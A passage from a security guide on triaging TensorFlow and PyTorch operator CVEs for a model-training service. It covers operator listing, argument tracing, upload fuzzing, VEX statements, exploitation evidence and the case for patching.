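Christou and colleagues cite an earlier Watson Discovery bulletin when they describe the attacker they assume. If IBM uses the phrase "specially-crafted request" to describe a TensorFlow memory error, they treat that error as a prime example of what IvySyn looks for.

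That is a reasonable scope for a bug-finding tool. But Christou and colleagues rely on IBM's wording, so their threat model isn't independent evidence that requests to Watson Discovery can reach these operators.

IBM's approach helps customers find which version of a product contains the updated package, while TensorFlow's helps its maintainers sort real attacks from large numbers of reproducers. A training service that relied only on IBM's approach would spend time on flaws its customers can't reach, and one that relied only on TensorFlow's might miss a JPEG bug or a crash in an unusual model. The service's own engineers can do better than either by tracing the path from an upload to each operator.

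### How to triage a training job

**The first step is to list the operators that run.** Engineers can use PyTorch's profiler to record the operators in a training step, or inspect the graphs of compiled TensorFlow functions. The list should cover data loading, the backward pass and any operators that the framework merges for speed. It should also cover the operators used in runs with a partial last batch, missing labels or other unusual but permitted data, because these may differ.

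**2. Match the operators and framework version to CVEs.** Searching by operator name can miss relevant CVEs. In its Watson Discovery bulletin, IBM identifies the TensorArrayConcatV2 flaw by an internal function called `Lookup` and never names the operator. Other flaws are in code that many operators share. For example, CVE-2020-15202 is in Shard, which TensorFlow's kernels use to divide work among processor threads. The code truncates large integers to a smaller type, which can cause reads or writes outside an array.

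**3. The risk depends on where the bad argument comes from.** An operation may process customer data even though the customer can't control the argument that causes the flaw. For example, StringNGrams turns text into short sequences of neighbouring words. The customer may supply the words, but CVE-2020-15205 involves `data_splits`, a list of where each text begins and ends, which the program normally calculates.

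The engineers should continue the trace until it reaches a constant in the program, a customer setting or the uploaded file. At every step, they should check whether the code guarantees a safe value for all inputs. A dictionary with a spare row for unknown products guarantees this, but a text search that returns −1 for unknown letters does not.

**4. Fuzz the upload interface.** The engineers should keep the model and settings fixed and change only what a customer could send. Each test should start with an ordinary upload and run through decoding, batching, the forward pass and the backward pass. Useful changes depend on the service:

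| Service | Data to try |
|---|---|
| Text | Empty answers, very long texts, unusual characters, missing fields |
| Images | Extreme dimensions, truncated files, many frames, incorrect file extensions |
| Tables | Blank cells, −1, a number just above the highest valid one, numbers near 2³¹ |
| Embeddings | Empty arrays, wrong number types, sparse positions outside the declared dimensions |

The engineers should run tests under a memory-error detector, such as AddressSanitizer on a CPU or compute-sanitizer on an Nvidia GPU. For AddressSanitizer, they need a version of the framework compiled with it enabled, because the compiler inserts the checks. If the service uses both CPUs and GPUs, they should test on both, since the kernels differ.

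A service can check its fuzz test by running it on an old framework version with a known flaw that an upload can trigger. A service that accepts animations could use TensorFlow 2.11.0, which a long enough GIF can crash. If the fuzzer can't detect the crash even when given a suitable starting file, a clean result on the current version is weak evidence that it is safe.

Even a good fuzzer can't test every possible upload, so a clean result is better evidence when the trace also shows that customers can't control the argument that triggers the bug.

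### Recording the result with VEX

VEX, or Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a machine-readable way to record whether a vulnerability affects a particular product. A VEX statement can mark the product as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". There are five standard reasons for choosing "not affected":

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The component isn't present | A PyTorch CVE in a service that doesn't include PyTorch |
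| The vulnerable code isn't present | A flaw in GPU code when the installed version supports only CPUs |
| The vulnerable code doesn't run | An XLA flaw in a service that never turns on XLA |
| An attacker can't control the vulnerable code | The AvgPoolGrad buffer overflow in a model with fixed pooling settings |
| Existing protections prevent the attack | The GIF overflow when the service rejects animations above a safe decoded size |

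The fourth reason fits many of the flaws that need model control. For the AvgPoolGrad overflow, CVE-2023-25664, the supporting evidence could include:

- the exact versions of the service and TensorFlow
- the lines of code that fix the pooling window and strides
- an explanation of why the original shape and the gradient always match
- the results of fuzzing the service with unusual photos and batch sizes

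The statement should also name the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new option for choosing the pooling window or a custom gradient function, so that a reviewer knows when to reopen the question. A low severity score or the bug's exclusion under TensorFlow's policy would be poor evidence, because neither describes the service's pipeline.

Vulnerability scanners can use VEX statements to suppress alerts, so a mistaken "not affected" status may hide a real vulnerability. If the public description doesn't identify which argument triggers the flaw, as with the XLA flaw in TensorListSplit, "under investigation" is the right status until someone examines the patch. If the service can install the fixed version, that may be quicker than finishing the investigation.

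### Has anyone exploited an operator flaw?

There appears to be no documented case of such an attack. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists none of the TensorFlow records counted in *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* or the 31 PyTorch records in *linuxfoundation pytorch Vulnerabilities*. Seventeen of the PyTorch records have public exploit code, so a lack of published exploits doesn't fully explain the absence of known attacks.

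0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* combines CISA's catalogue with other flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. At the end of November 2026, it had 1,825 entries and listed neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch as a vendor. This vendor check is weaker than the two product counts, because the tracker could list TensorFlow under Google or PyTorch under Meta.

The estimated probability of a future attack is also low for at least one operator flaw. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2023-25664* lists a 0.4% chance that someone will exploit the AvgPoolGrad overflow in the next 30 days, even though the flaw's severity score is 7.5. This estimate comes from EPSS, a statistical model, and covers attacks anywhere, so it can't show whether a particular service is vulnerable.

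Attackers have instead exploited software that manages or connects AI systems. CISA's additions in 2026 include:

- MLflow, which manages machine-learning projects. According to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, an attacker can make an exposed server send requests without logging in.
- LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' language models, which eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists among seven additions in September.
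- GPUStack, a tool for managing GPU servers, which appears in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026).

*The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*, by the security company Expel, covers more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and finds evidence of exploitation for 4.2%. Expel counts public demonstrations and high EPSS scores as evidence, so attackers may have used a smaller share. Neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch is among the ten products it profiles. Its examples include six flaws in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications. Most of these flaws come from weak checks on who may run code or workflows. An attacker would usually find such a flaw easier to exploit than one in a pooling operator inside a private training job.

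The absence of reports is better evidence against widespread code execution than against occasional crashes. A company might restart a failed training job without learning that a customer caused the failure deliberately. Even if its engineers found the malicious file, they might remove it without reporting an attack.

### Why patch flaws that customers can't reach?

Updating often takes less time than triage. Moving from TensorFlow 2.11.0 to 2.12.0 fixed all 21 flaws from March 2023. Examining them at an hour each would take nearly three working days, and several would still be unclear. Triage is more useful for deciding whether an update is urgent, or for protecting a service that can't update yet because a newer version would break its models.

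An update can also fix bugs that have no CVE, such as the JPEG parsing bugs that TensorFlow's policy excludes. TensorFlow's maintainers still advise users to install the latest security patches.

The service may change too. An engineer might turn on XLA to speed up training, add an image-size option or start accepting embeddings. Each change could expose an old flaw that triage had correctly dismissed, and an engineer who has never read the original assessment could easily overlook the connection.

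Patching matters more when several customers' jobs share a process, because memory corruption could then stop other customers' training or expose or alter their data. TensorFlow's maintainers make users responsible for isolating customers from one another, and don't treat problems caused by missing isolation as vulnerabilities.

Separate processes help contain crashes, but an attacker who runs code in one may still have access to shared files, passwords or the network. A sandbox with access to only one customer's data would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

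Updates can introduce new problems. PyTorch 1.5.0 accidentally disabled some GPU index checks, and version 2.8.0 stopped checking sparse tensors when loading them. Engineers should rerun the upload fuzzing after each update, including the cases that the previous version handled safely.
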